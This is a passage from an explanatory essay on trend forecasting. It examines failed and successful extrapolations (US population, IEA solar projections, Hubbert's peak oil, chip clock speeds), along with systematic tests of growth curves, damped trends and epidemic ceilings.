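| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |

The update made the forecast worse. Growth had been unusually slow during the Depression of the 1930s, and including those years in the fit made part of the slowdown look like the approach of a ceiling. Pearl and colleagues wrote that both curves fitted the past very well and that they would have to wait for the 1950 census to know which was better. A logistic fit to the counts up to 2000, also in the Texas A&M data, puts the ceiling at 443 million, whereas the same method had earlier given 197 million and 184 million.

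The forecast was wrong because births rose sharply after the Second World War and a change in the law in 1965 opened the country to more immigrants. Pearl and Reed could hardly have foreseen either in 1920. They had always said that the population would stay on its curve only if there was no serious change in the economic, social or natural conditions of its growth. That condition was sensible, but it removed much of the forecast's value, since some such change is very likely over eighty years. They could have known, however, that the ceiling of 197 million came from the shape of the curve and not from any measured limit on food, land or jobs.

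An exponential forecast would have done worse, though. The population grew by 21% between 1900 and 1910. At that rate it would have reached 163 million in 1940, which is about 25% too high, and 512 million in 2000, which is 82% too high. Pearl and Reed correctly predicted that growth would slow, but they set the limit too low, and their logistic forecast for 2000 was 34% too low.

### Solar power in the World Energy Outlook

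The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries on energy, publishes long-range projections in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. For many years, its main scenario projected that the world would keep adding solar capacity at roughly the current yearly rate, but annual installations kept growing.

The researcher Auke Hoekstra made this pattern famous with a chart that has one line for each edition and another for the actual figures. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook* describes how the error repeats. Each edition raises the starting point to the latest figure but keeps the path flat after the first year, so the agency was correcting the level every year without changing the trend.

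According to Pulse Ghana, the IEA projected in early 2016 that the world would add about 50 GW of solar capacity a year, after which growth would level out and start to decline. The world added more than 70 GW in 2016. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reports that the IEA's 2018 baseline scenario had yearly additions declining to 90 GW by 2035. By 2023, actual additions were above 300 GW a year on any of the usual counts.

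Constant additions make growth linear, so total capacity still rises and the forecast doesn't sound like a plateau. But it assumes that additions stop increasing at the date of publication, which again puts an inflection point in the present, this time without anyone needing to fit an S-curve.

Lower costs prolonged the trend. Manufacturers made panels more cheaply as they produced more of them, and governments helped create the market with subsidies and guaranteed prices. The IEA has long said that its scenarios show where governments' adopted or announced policies would lead, and that they are not forecasts. This explains some of the gap, since governments kept adding new policies. It doesn't explain why the scenarios had additions levelling off when panels were getting cheaper every year, and many readers used the main scenario as a forecast anyway.

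Of the six, this is the clearest case of an error that the forecaster could have corrected. One low projection may be bad luck, but several in a row, all too low for the same reason, gave the agency evidence about its method. It eventually changed course. Carbon Brief's *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision* covers an increase in the agency's medium-term forecast for all renewables. *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024) reports that the 2024 *Outlook* projects solar generation to quadruple by 2030 and become the largest source of electricity by 2033.

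### Peak oil

In March 1956 the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert told a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute that oil production in the United States would peak in about 1965, or about 1970 if there was much more oil than he thought. Production peaked in 1970 and declined for 38 years. It then rose again, and by 2018 it was above its 1970 peak.

Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, took the ceiling from geologists' estimates of how much oil the country could ever produce, not from the production data. His main case used 150 billion barrels, of which the country had already produced 52.5 billion. On a chart of yearly production, the area under the curve is the total amount produced, so the curve had to start and end at zero and enclose 150 billion barrels. Hubbert drew the rest of the curve by hand, but these constraints left him little freedom. Production was still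 rising, so the peak lay in the future, but a peak much after 1965 would leave too little oil for the long decline.

He then repeated the exercise with 200 billion barrels. The extra 50 billion was as much as eight fields the size of East Texas, one of the largest ever found, yet it delayed the peak by only five years. When production is high and rising, even a large addition to the total is used up quickly, so errors of up to a third in the ceiling had a fairly small effect on the date.

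*M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (Deming, 2023) reports that annual US oil production fell from 3.5 billion barrels in 1970 to 1.8 billion in 2008, then rose to 4.0 billion in 2018 and 4.5 billion in 2019. The 2019 figure was more than 13 times the production Hubbert's main curve predicted for that year. By 2021 Americans had extracted 239 billion barrels in total, 39 billion more than his higher estimate of all they would ever extract.

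New technology caused the reversal. Companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid, to extract oil from shale and other dense rock. The 1,000 billion barrels of American "oil shale" that Hubbert listed separately from crude oil are a different resource. Oil shale contains solid organic matter that has to be heated to make oil, whereas the recent boom comes from liquid oil trapped in rock that older wells could not drain.

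His ceiling therefore depended on technology as well as geology. He counted the oil that producers could extract with the methods of the time, which he noted was only about a third of the oil underground. He expected better methods to come slowly and to soften the decline after the peak, with little effect on the peak's date, and he was right about the 1970 peak.

Deming considers the method worthless from the start, because Hubbert wrote that a production curve can have several peaks and gave Illinois as an example. Production there peaked in the early twentieth century and declined for about 25 years, until seismic surveys found new fields and led to a much larger peak in 1940. A forecaster who knew about Illinois should not have treated a single peak for the whole country as the only possible outcome. This objection is sound, although Deming's paper is polemical and spends pages on Hubbert's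 politics in the 1930s, which have no bearing on the curve.

The forecast still had value. Hubbert gave a date 14 years ahead, and an oil company or government that planned for falling production from 1970 would have been right for almost four decades. His method could estimate when the oil recoverable with existing technology would begin to run short, but it could not rule out new technology that would make more oil recoverable.

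The same method failed much sooner for the world than for the United States. In 1956 Hubbert assumed that the world would produce 1,250 billion barrels in total and predicted a peak around 2000. According to *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy*, he later raised the total to about 2,000 billion barrels but moved the peak earlier, to about 1995. Deming cites a 1998 forecast by Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère of a peak soon after 2000. Sandberg and colleagues collected many such forecasts and found that world production had kept increasing. They point out that these forecasters had plenty of data and a reasonable premise, since the amount of oil is finite and extraction must eventually become too expensive. The premise implied a limit on total production, but estimates of that limit kept changing as companies found new fields and learned to extract more from old ones.

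### What ended or prolonged each trend

| Trend | What the forecast missed | Kind of cause | Could the forecaster have known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed record | Satellites and missiles replaced fast aircraft | Lost demand and cost | The heat limit of the engines, yes; the lost demand, only by guessing |
| World population | Couples had fewer children | Changed behaviour, some policy | They named the cause but thought it unlikely without pressure |
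| Nuclear capacity | Slower growth in electricity use, expensive plants, public opposition | Lost demand, cost and policy | They named the causes but did not put numbers on them |
| US population | More births after the war, more immigration later | Changed behaviour and policy | No, but they could have known that the ceiling had no independent support |
| Solar additions | Cheaper panels and continued subsidies | Cost, new technology and policy | Yes, after a few editions |
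| Oil production | Extraction from dense rock, new fields | New technology | In part, from the history of Illinois |

No trend in the table ended because it reached a physical limit. Physical limits do stop some trends, as heat stopped the rise of processor clock speeds in the 2000s, but in these cases they were either far away or applied to a single technology. The supply of oil underground is finite, but Hubbert based his limit on what the drilling methods of his day could reach.

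Costs and family decisions slowed some trends and sustained others. High costs held back nuclear power, while falling costs kept solar power growing. Couples who wanted fewer children ended the hyperbolic growth of world population, while American couples who wanted more pushed the US population past Pearl and Reed's ceiling. A forecaster who knows that a trend depends on such causes knows what to watch, but not yet whether the trend will level off or continue.

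In four of the six cases, the forecasters described the weak point themselves but published numbers that took little or no account of it. Von Foerster and colleagues discussed family size, and Goodman and Krymm discussed how demand responds to prices. Pearl and Reed made their forecast conditional on stable conditions, and Hubbert described a region where production had peaked twice. Their forecasts would have been more useful with a second number that assumed the caveat came true. Hubbert did this for the size of the reserves, and the second of his two dates proved correct.

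### Why famous failures cannot show how often forecasts fail

People remember these six cases because the forecasts failed so badly or made a good story, so the cases don't show how often trend forecasts fail. Whether 950 of 1,000 published forecasts turned out well or only 500 did, someone picking the six most striking failures might write the same chapter.

The even split between the two kinds of failure isn't informative either, because the examples were chosen to give three of each for comparison. Astral Codex Ten has a mock hall of fame for people who saw an S-curve too soon, which includes the solar projections, a 2026 curve fitted to AI data, and United Nations projections that birth rates in many countries would soon stop falling. All three predicted a levelling-off too early, as expected in an essay that argues against that mistake. A writer with the opposite view could choose the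 airspeed record, doomsday and nuclear power forecasts, and conclude that trends always end sooner than people think.

Selection also affects which of a single forecaster's projections become well known. pv magazine describes a study of every *World Energy Outlook* published from 1993 to 2022, which found that the IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for renewables were much too low. The solar projections became an internet joke, but few people have seen a chart of the demand projections.

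Whether a forecast failed can also depend on when it is checked. Hubbert's forecast for the United States looked excellent in 2000 and poor in 2020. Pearl and Reed's forecast stayed within 4% of the actual figure for thirty years, and the doomsday formula's critics still looked wrong in 1994, judging only by population size. A study of how often forecasts succeed would have to set the date of the check in advance and choose the forecasts by a rule that ignores how they turned out.

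## How well simple extrapolation has done in systematic tests

To find out how often extrapolation works, researchers have to apply one method to many trends and count every result. They have done this for the costs of industrial products, the spread of telephones and about a thousand business series. Simple methods usually did at least as well as elaborate ones, and for technology costs the size of the errors was fairly predictable.

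### How an out-of-sample test works

An out-of-sample test checks a method against data that were not used to fit it. The tester picks a cut-off date, fits the curve to the data up to that date and predicts the later years. The tester then scores the predictions against the actual data, for example by their average percentage error, and repeats the process with later cut-off dates until the data run out.

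One simple way to extrapolate US census counts is to assume that the population will grow by the same percentage in the next decade as in the last. With data up to 1940, this rule predicts 141.2 million people for 1950, which is 6.6% too low. With data up to 1950, the forecast for 1960 is 3.1% too low, and with data up to 1960, the forecast for 1970 is 4.6% too high. The average ten-year error, ignoring direction, is 4.8%. Errors can be much larger over twenty years. The forecast for 1960 using data up to 1940 is 16% too low.

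The result can still mislead if the tester tries thirty methods and reports only the best one. Overlapping forecasts are another problem. Forecasts for 2000 made in 1990 and 1991 miss mostly because of the same events, so a thousand such forecasts contain much less information than a thousand independent ones.

### Choosing among growth curves

Several researchers compared growth curves in this way in the 1980s and 1990s, including Young (1993), who described *Technological growth curves* as a competition of forecasting models. *Technological forecasting models and their applications in capital recovery* (Kateregga, 1987) applied six curves to 22 historical cases of technological growth and to ten telephone companies that were replacing electromechanical exchanges with computer-controlled ones. How closely a curve fitted the past was only weakly related to how well it forecast. The Gompertz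 curve, the Fisher-Pry curve (a logistic curve for the share a new technology takes from an old one) and a curve based on the normal distribution did better than two others, especially early on. At high levels of adoption, all six did about equally well.

The ceiling was known in the telephone cases, since a company cannot replace more than all of its exchanges. The choice of curve still mattered, but these cases don't test how well the curves perform when the forecaster also has to estimate the ceiling.

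Meade and Islam (1995), in *Forecasting with growth curves*, compared 17 curves on 25 series of telephone use from 15 countries, scoring them on the last 10 or 11 years of data. Nobody knows the true curve behind a real series, so in *Technological Forecasting* (1998) they also used data simulated from known curves. They sorted 29 models from the literature into three classes by when the inflection point comes. Measures of fit did not reliably pick out the right model, and identifying the class was easier than identifying the best curve within it. Sandberg and colleagues quote Meade and Islam's conclusion that a time series contains too little evidence for a forecaster to recognise the model behind it.

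Rival curves differ so little over the years used for fitting that noise can easily change which one fits best. A curve with an extra parameter also has an advantage, because it can fit some of the noise.

Meade and Islam's answer was to combine forecasts, and the combined forecasts tended to beat the individual models. Two forecasts of the US population in 2000 show why this can work. The exponential was 82% too high, and Pearl and Reed's logistic curve was 34% too low. Their ordinary average is 24% too high, and their geometric mean, which suits quantities that grow by percentages, is 9% too high. Averaging helps here because the errors are in opposite directions. It would not have helped with the nuclear forecasts of the 1970s, which were all too high.

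In a later review, *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations* (2001), Meade and Islam concluded that no single curve is best for every process and that simpler ones tend to forecast better. They also found that forecasts using a fixed ceiling estimated from the data are hard to beat. The review covers products spreading through a limited number of buyers, where some ceiling certainly exists, and a method that is hard to beat can still be inaccurate if the alternatives are no better. The finding can therefore be consistent with the evidence that early data don't show where the ceiling is.

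### The costs of 53 technologies

In the most informative test of technology trends, *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond collected cost or price series for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, plastics and milk. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one, they went back to past dates and used only the previous six years of data to forecast every later year, up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts.

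Their model is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t-1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change in y, and n is a random shock. μ is called the drift, and a drift of -0.10 means the cost falls by about 10% a year. The forecast starts from the latest cost and extends the average change, so it is an exponential trend with no floor or bend.

The model differs from a line fitted through all the points in how it treats surprises. If a shortage doubles the price of a material, a fitted line implies that the price will soon return to its old path. In a random walk the shock stays, and later changes start from the new price. Shocks therefore accumulate, and the expected squared error τ years ahead is proportional to

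τ + τ²/m

where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from measuring the drift imperfectly, an error that repeats every year and dominates once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back. With m = 5, the sum is 1.2 at one year and 100 at twenty years, so the typical error is about nine times as large.

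The real errors grew with distance in almost exactly this way, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple model predicts. Good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with one extra parameter, θ, which they set at 0.63 for all technologies to match the observed errors. An average over the individual series gave only 0.25. The overall width of their error bands is therefore partly fitted to the same data used to test it. The match across twenty distances is stronger evidence, because adjusting one parameter could not have produced it.

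They detected no bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few series are long enough to test this. Errors also fell as the window of past data grew from 4 to 16 yearly changes, as one would expect if rates of improvement are fairly stable.

The sample has weaknesses. Farmer and Lafond selected series mainly by availability, and 39 of the 53 are chemicals or metals. Most of the chemical prices come from a book published in 1972, so they stop before the oil crisis that ruined the nuclear forecasts. Milk, with 79 years of data, supplies about a fifth of the forecasts, although weighting all technologies equally did not change the pattern. More seriously, Farmer and Lafond used each complete series to filter for falling costs. This removed nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, but a forecaster at the start of the series could not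 have known to exclude it.

### An error band for solar panels

Farmer and Lafond used the method to forecast the price of solar modules from 2013, when they cost $0.82 per watt. The forecast used 33 yearly changes in the logarithm of the price, with a drift of -0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the drift alone gives 0.82 × e^(-1.7), or 15 cents. The simple error term is 17 + 17²/33 = 25.8, and their correction for runs of good and bad years raises it to 47.4. Multiplying the square root of 47.4 by 0.15 gives a standard deviation of 1.03 for the logarithm of the 2030 price. Two standard deviations either way means multiplying or dividing the forecast price by 7.9.

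| Year | Middle forecast, per watt | 95% range, per watt |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

The prices are in 2013 dollars. The range for 2030 covers both a near-total collapse in price and no progress, with a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The model has no ceiling or floor, but it still gives some probability to a trend that stops, because a long run of bad shocks looks the same as a plateau. Faster trends have wider bands because, across the 53 technologies, the yearly noise rose almost in proportion to the speed of improvement.

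The success with costs does not necessarily extend to adoption. In the same paper, Farmer and Lafond noted that if solar energy kept growing at the same rate, it would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027, but it is nowhere near that share. They said they had not tested their method on production. Unlike a cost, which can halve many times without reaching zero, a share of energy use cannot exceed 100% and meets obstacles well before that.

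Knowing how much of a technology will be produced has improved cost forecasts less than one might expect. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage with every doubling of total past production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts that use this law and known future production with forecasts based only on time, and finds their errors highly correlated. An earlier comparison that Farmer and Lafond cite found the two methods about equally accurate.

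Other researchers doubt that smooth trends describe technology well. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* examines the performance of 25 technologies in six markets and finds that neither Moore's law nor Kryder's law, its counterpart for hard disks, holds for all technologies even within one market. It proposes a "step and wait" model, in which performance jumps and then pauses. Such steps can still average out to a smooth trend over long periods, but if progress does come in steps, a few flat years are weak evidence of a ceiling.

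### Trends that fade

A damped trend is a compromise between extending a trend in full and ignoring it. The forecast h periods ahead is

level + (φ + φ² + ... + φ^h) × b

where b is the current gain per period and φ, the damping parameter, usually lies between 0 and 1. At φ = 1 the trend continues unchanged, and at φ = 0 the forecast is flat. The method, a form of exponential smoothing, estimates the level and the gain as weighted averages in which recent observations count most.

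Suppose sales stand at 100 and are rising by 10 a year, with φ = 0.9. The expected gains are then 9, 8.1, 7.3 and so on. The forecast is 137 after five years and 159 after ten, compared with 150 and 200 for the undamped trend. The forecaster doesn't have to choose a ceiling, but the formula implies one. The gains can't add up to more than φ/(1-φ) times b, or 90 here, so the forecast levels off at 190. This limit is not an estimate of where sales must stop, because it changes with new data. If sales reach 110 next year and are still rising by 10 a year, it moves up to 200.

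Gardner began work on the damped-trend method because forecasts of demand for repair parts were too high and left excess stocks. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested it on 1,001 series from the M-competition, a contest that scored forecasting methods on data withheld from them. It was more accurate than a linear trend, especially for forecasts far ahead. According to Armstrong (2001), in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, damping also made large errors less likely. Gardner (1999), in *Rule-based Forecasting vs. Damped-trend Exponential Smoothing*, found that the method performed about as well as more complicated systems that use rules to choose and adjust forecasts. *Damped trend exponential smoothing* reports that the method did well in many later studies.

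Armstrong reviewed 32 studies that compared exponential smoothing with something more complex. Complexity brought no gain in 18, made forecasts worse in nine and improved them in five. One of these studies tested six methods on 98 annual sales series, and curves that included the square of time were especially inaccurate. In a separate group of eight studies, allowing for acceleration or deceleration made forecasts better in one and worse in five. Armstrong notes that none of the eight covered situations where acceleration would be expected, such as the early sales of a new product.

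### Do business results carry over to technology?

Business series differ from technology trends in ways that affect damping. Demand for spare parts fluctuates around a slowly changing level, so an apparent trend is often just a few months of high demand by chance. The M-competition's forecasts also extended only 18 months for monthly series and six years for annual ones. According to Armstrong, 70% of the monthly and quarterly series needed damping, but only 20% of the annual ones did. Technology data are usually annual.

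The cost data also suggest that technology trends fade slowly. If costs typically followed a damped trend with φ = 0.9, an undamped forecast 11 years ahead would overestimate progress by almost five years' worth. A bias of that size would probably have been visible in Farmer and Lafond's test. The slightly slower progress they found beyond 11 years is compatible with weaker damping.

Damping is also much harder to calibrate for an exponential trend. A forecaster would apply the formula to the logarithm of the level, so that each period adds fewer doublings than the last. For a quantity that now doubles every year, φ = 0.8 allows four more doublings in total, a 16-fold rise. A value of 0.9 allows nine, a 512-fold rise, and 0.95 allows 19, a rise of about 524,000-fold. After one year, however, the three forecasts are 1.74, 1.87 and 1.93 times the starting level, and a forecaster with noisy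 data could hardly tell them apart.

The preference for simplicity probably carries over to other series better than any particular value of φ, because it appears in sales, population and telephone data, and because every extra parameter has to be estimated from the same limited data, whatever the series measures.

### Whether to include a bend of unknown date

These results bear on the dispute about whether a growth forecast should include an estimate of when growth will level off. Those who want one argue that leaving it out protects no one, since an investor who never asked when a market would stop rising loses as much money as one who asked and guessed wrong. They prefer a rough range for the ceiling, which others can criticise, to a trend line with no stated limit.

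Their opponents reply that a forecaster can end the chart earlier. A bend adds at least one parameter that the early data cannot determine.

Farmer and Lafond faced a similar choice with θ. It probably differs between technologies, but their series were too short to estimate it reliably for each one, so they used a single value for all. This introduced a small known error but avoided a large random one. For the same reason, it makes sense to leave a bend out of a short forecast, where it has little effect. The case for leaving it out weakens as the forecast lengthens and the bend matters more.

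A calculation shows how long that can take. Suppose a quantity is doubling every year and follows a logistic curve whose inflection point is six years away. One forecaster extends the exponential, while another makes the typical error of early S-curve fits and puts the inflection point today.

| Years ahead | Exponential forecast | S-curve bending today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 times too high | 3.7 times too low |
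| 6 | 2 times too high | 16 times too low |
| 9 | 9 times too high | 29 times too low |
| 12 | 64 times too high | 32 times too low |

The exponential stays more accurate than the S-curve until about year 11, five years after the real inflection point. By then growth has almost stopped, and anyone looking at the chart would say that the S-curve forecaster had been right. If the inflection point really is today, the S-curve is correct from the start and the exponential is already four times too high after three years. Which mistake is worse also depends on the decision, since building too many power stations and preparing for too small an epidemic do different kinds of damage.

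A forecaster can allow for both curves instead of choosing one. Meade and Islam's results suggest averaging several curves with different ceilings, which allows for a bend without fixing its date. An error band like the one for solar modules also allows for a bend, and forecasters can set its width from the errors of past forecasts. Neither method shows which future is likely for a particular trend. Armstrong thinks the series alone seldom shows whether a trend will bend, and that people who know what drives the trend can judge better.

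## Finding a ceiling from causes, and whether a new technology can raise it

People who know what drives a trend can look for its ceiling without fitting a curve. They name what drives the growth, find which driver must run out first, estimate when, and ask what could replace it. The last step is usually the hardest, because the replacement may not exist yet. Even Astral Codex Ten, which mocks premature S-curve forecasts, considers understanding the process the best way to predict how long a trend will last.

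### An epidemic in four steps

An infection spreads when infected people meet people who can still catch it, and the supply of susceptible people is what must run out first. At the start, each case infects R0 others. When only a share s of the population is still susceptible, each case infects R0 × s others, provided that people mix evenly. Cases stop increasing when this number falls to 1, which means when s falls to 1/R0. In a population of P people, the number who are no longer susceptible is then

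L = P(1 - 1/R0)

In a town of 100,000, L is 50,000 if R0 is 2 and 75,000 if R0 is 4.

What L limits depends on the disease. Some infections, such as gonorrhoea, leave no lasting immunity, so people who recover can catch them again. If y people are infected, and each passes the infection on at a rate β and recovers at a rate r, then

y' = βy(1 - y/P) - ry

Since R0 is β/r, rearranging gives the logistic equation, y' = k(1 - y/L)y, where k = β - r and L is the ceiling. With an R0 of 2, the number of people in the town infected at any one time would settle at 50,000.

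If the infection does leave immunity, L is the herd-immunity threshold. Active cases start to fall once total infections reach L, but people who are still infected keep infecting others, so the total rises past L. In the standard model, an unchecked epidemic eventually reaches about 80% of the population if R0 is 2 and 98% if it is 4. A forecaster who took L for the final number of infections in the town would underestimate it by 30,000 and 23,000 respectively.

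L can be estimated without late data. The census gives P, and in this simple model R0 = 1 + kD, where D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine the growth rate k fairly well, and doctors can measure D by observing patients. If D is 10 days, R0 is about 2 when cases double every week and about 4 when they double every 2.3 days. Errors in D lead to errors in L. If D is really 5 days and cases double weekly, R0 is 1.5 and L is only 33,000.

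The date of the inflection point is less sensitive to errors in the ceiling, L, as it was for Hubbert's oil peak. If 100 people in the town have the disease that leaves no immunity, and cases double weekly, the inflection point comes after nine weeks when L is 50,000 and only four days later when L is 75,000.

Real outbreaks depart from the formula because its assumptions are seldom true. People don't mix evenly, and those with the most contacts tend to catch a disease early. Once they are immune, it spreads more slowly among the rest, which lowers the threshold. Vaccines and earlier infections reduce the number of susceptible people from the start, while births, new arrivals and fading immunity add to it. People also stay at home when they hear of deaths, so cases can level off far below L and rise again when they go out. Finally, a new variant can raise the threshold. If R0 rises from 2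 to 4, cases will grow again in a town that has just reached herd immunity at 50,000, because the threshold is now 75,000.

### The ceiling of a technology and the ceiling of its function

A new technology can raise a ceiling much as a new variant does. An ordinary incandescent bulb gives about 15 lumens of light per watt. A hotter filament would give more, but it would soon burn out. This ceiling applies to incandescent bulbs, not to lighting in general. Fluorescent tubes reached about 100 lumens per watt, and the best LED lamps exceed 200.

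Lighting as a whole also has a ceiling. A lamp that turned all its electricity into white light would give roughly 300 to 400 lumens per watt, depending on the mix of colours. That is less than double what the best LEDs give, and no invention can exceed it. A forecaster therefore has to decide which ceiling is relevant. A filament manufacturer needs to know the ceiling for incandescent bulbs, while someone forecasting a country's electricity use needs to know the ceiling for lighting as a whole.

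A series of S-curves can add up to something close to an exponential when each new technology has a higher ceiling than the last. Suppose three technologies serve the same function and have ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000 units. Each follows a logistic curve that initially grows a hundredfold per decade, and their inflection points come in years 10, 20 and 30.

| Year | First technology | Second technology | Third technology | Total | Total if the third is ten years late |
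|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| 15 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 1.0 | 19 | 18 |
| 20 | 9.9 | 50 | 9.9 | 70 | 60 |
| 25 | 10 | 91 | 91 | 192 | 102 |
| 30 | 10 | 99 | 500 | 609 | 119 |

The total grows about tenfold per decade and stays within 15% of an exponential in the years shown. The first and second technologies each stop growing before long, but a plot of the total alone would show a steady trend.

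If the third technology comes ten years late, the total grows by only 17% between years 25 and 30 instead of tripling. A forecaster in year 30 would see what looks like a nearly complete S-curve, but the total then rises to 201 in year 35 and 610 in year 40. The eventual ceiling is the same as it would have been without the delay.

### Computer chips after the end of the gigahertz race

For decades, chip makers increased clock speed and the number of transistors together. Clock speed is the number of steps a processor takes per second, and transistors are the tiny switches that make up a chip. Moore's law concerns the number of transistors. In 1965, Gordon Moore predicted that this number would keep doubling every year and pass 65,000 by 1975 (Kogge, 2011, *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*). He later lengthened the doubling time to two years.

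Clock speed rose because smaller transistors switch faster and because designers divided the work into shorter steps. Dennard scaling, a recipe for shrinking transistors that Robert Dennard of IBM worked out in the early 1970s, kept power use manageable. In the ideal case described in KubeDojo's *The Multicore Wall*, each generation of transistors was about 30% smaller and 40% faster than the last, and ran at a lower voltage. A transistor's power use is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), the square of its voltage and its switching frequency. The table shows the factor by which each quantity changes in one generation.

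| Quantity | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 1 |
| Frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 2 | 2 |
| Power per square millimetre | 1 | 2 |

With falling voltage, the chip gets faster and denser without getting hotter. With constant voltage, every generation doubles the heat from each square millimetre.

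The trend depended on lowering voltage, which could not continue. A transistor that works at a lower voltage has to switch on more easily, so it also leaks more current when it is off, roughly ten times as much for every tenth of a volt. jpluimers (2025), in *Dennard scaling*, quotes an account that dates the breakdown to about 2005–2007 and gives leakage as the main reason. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reports that chip power, after growing exponentially for years, had reached a plateau because further increases made little economic sense. Clock speeds stalled as well, because raising them takes more power.

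In November 2004 Intel introduced a Pentium 4 that ran at 3.8 gigahertz (GHz), or 3.8 billion steps a second. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* treats that chip as the end of the rise in clock speeds and cites predictions from 2002 of 30 GHz by 2010. Those predictions simply extended the trend. Intel's processors had gone from 16 megahertz in 1985 to 3.8 GHz in 2004, doubling every 2.4 years, and at that pace the 3 GHz chips of late 2002 would have led to 30 GHz in 2010. Desktop processors in 2010 still ran below 4 GHz. According to why-how's *Why CPU clock speeds stopped climbing*, the fastest consumer chips of 2026 still run below 10 GHz, while the old trend would have taken them to about 2,000 GHz.

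Engineers had foreseen the problem. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a forum post on the history of chip forecasts, reports that all the leakage problems were already in the 2001 edition of the industry's shared roadmap. Yet Ray Kurzweil's chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* used the roadmap's 2002 update to continue the rise to 2016. The roadmap's editors had identified the driver that would run out, but they expected engineers to work around the limit in time.

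Recognising the ceiling did not immediately produce good forecasts either. In 2006 Naffziger showed a table in which each past generation had cut the energy needed for one logic operation to a little over 35% of the previous level, close to the Dennard ideal, but future generations would cut it only to above 50%. The 2007 roadmap started from 4.7 GHz and allowed clock speed to rise by at most a quarter per generation. Five generations at that maximum rate would have reached 14 GHz.

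Transistor counts kept rising. *Looking to the Future* reports 15 billion transistors on a graphics processor that Nvidia introduced in 2016, about 120 times as many as on the 3.8 GHz Pentium 4. That is a doubling every 20 months, but this overstates the trend because Nvidia's chip has more than five times the area. The number of transistors per square millimetre doubled about every two and a half years. In 2024 Nvidia announced a processor with 208 billion transistors, spread over two pieces of silicon rather than one.

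The table of scaling factors also shows why transistor counts could keep growing without increases in frequency. If frequency stays constant, a new generation needs to cut voltage by only about 15% to keep the heat per square millimetre unchanged, compared with 30% under Dennard's recipe. Chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip.

How much this helped depended on the task. If a share q of a program's work has to happen in sequence, n cores can speed it up by a factor of at most

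1/(q + (1 - q)/n)

If a tenth of a program's work must be done in sequence, even a thousand cores make it less than ten times faster. Graphics and neural network training divide well across cores, so the computing power available for them kept growing quickly. For programs that nobody could divide, the end of rising clock speeds was close to a plateau. A forecaster judging whether computing had levelled off in 2005 therefore had to know what the buyer wanted to compute.

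### Whether technologies follow S-curves

Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, popularised the technology S-curve among managers in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). In his account, a new technology improves slowly while engineers learn to use it, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its physical limit. He advised companies to switch to a successor before that happens. Foster plotted performance against the effort spent improving it, not time, so levelling off over time can simply be the result of companies ending their research funding. His evidence was a set of case histories, including sailing ships and the fibres that reinforce tyres, which illustrate the pattern but can't establish how common it is.

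Clayton Christensen tested the idea on the disk-drive industry in two papers published in 1992. Part I of *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* covers components such as the heads that read and write data. Their performance followed S-curves, but the curves flattened at different levels in different companies. Some firms got far more performance from an old component than rivals that had abandoned it, and firms that switched early gained no advantage. Christensen concluded that progress may stop because managers expect it to stop and move their engineers elsewhere.

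*Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992) covers new designs for the whole drive, such as smaller formats. Newcomers had the advantage in these designs, while established firms did better in components. Small drives first sold to customers who cared about size. They stored less than the large drives they later displaced, so a forecaster who tracked only capacity, the usual measure, would have overlooked them. Christensen's study is more systematic than Foster's, but it covers a single, unusually fast-moving industry.

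Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis ran a broader test. *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution* (2004) examined performance data for 23 technologies, and their journal article *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005) reported on 14 technologies from four markets. Many did not follow a single S-curve. Their performance stayed flat for long periods and then jumped, sometimes repeatedly. The performance curves of some rival technologies crossed several times and others never crossed, although the textbook picture requires them to cross once.

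Part of this result may come from how they measured performance. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, a later study from the same research programme, each data point is the best product on sale in that year. This measure can't fall, and it stays flat until someone sells a better product, so it rises in steps even if the technology improves steadily in the laboratory. The steps don't rule out an S-curve over several decades.

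The later study's step-and-wait model uses the technology's own past and other technologies to estimate how long the next jump will take to arrive and how large it will be. It predicted the most recent five years more accurately than Gompertz curves and the Bass model, a standard S-curve for sales of new products. This suggests comparing a pause with the technology's earlier pauses. Four flat years are weak evidence of a ceiling for a technology that has often gone five years between improvements, but much stronger evidence for one that used to improve every year.

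### The objection that something will always replace it

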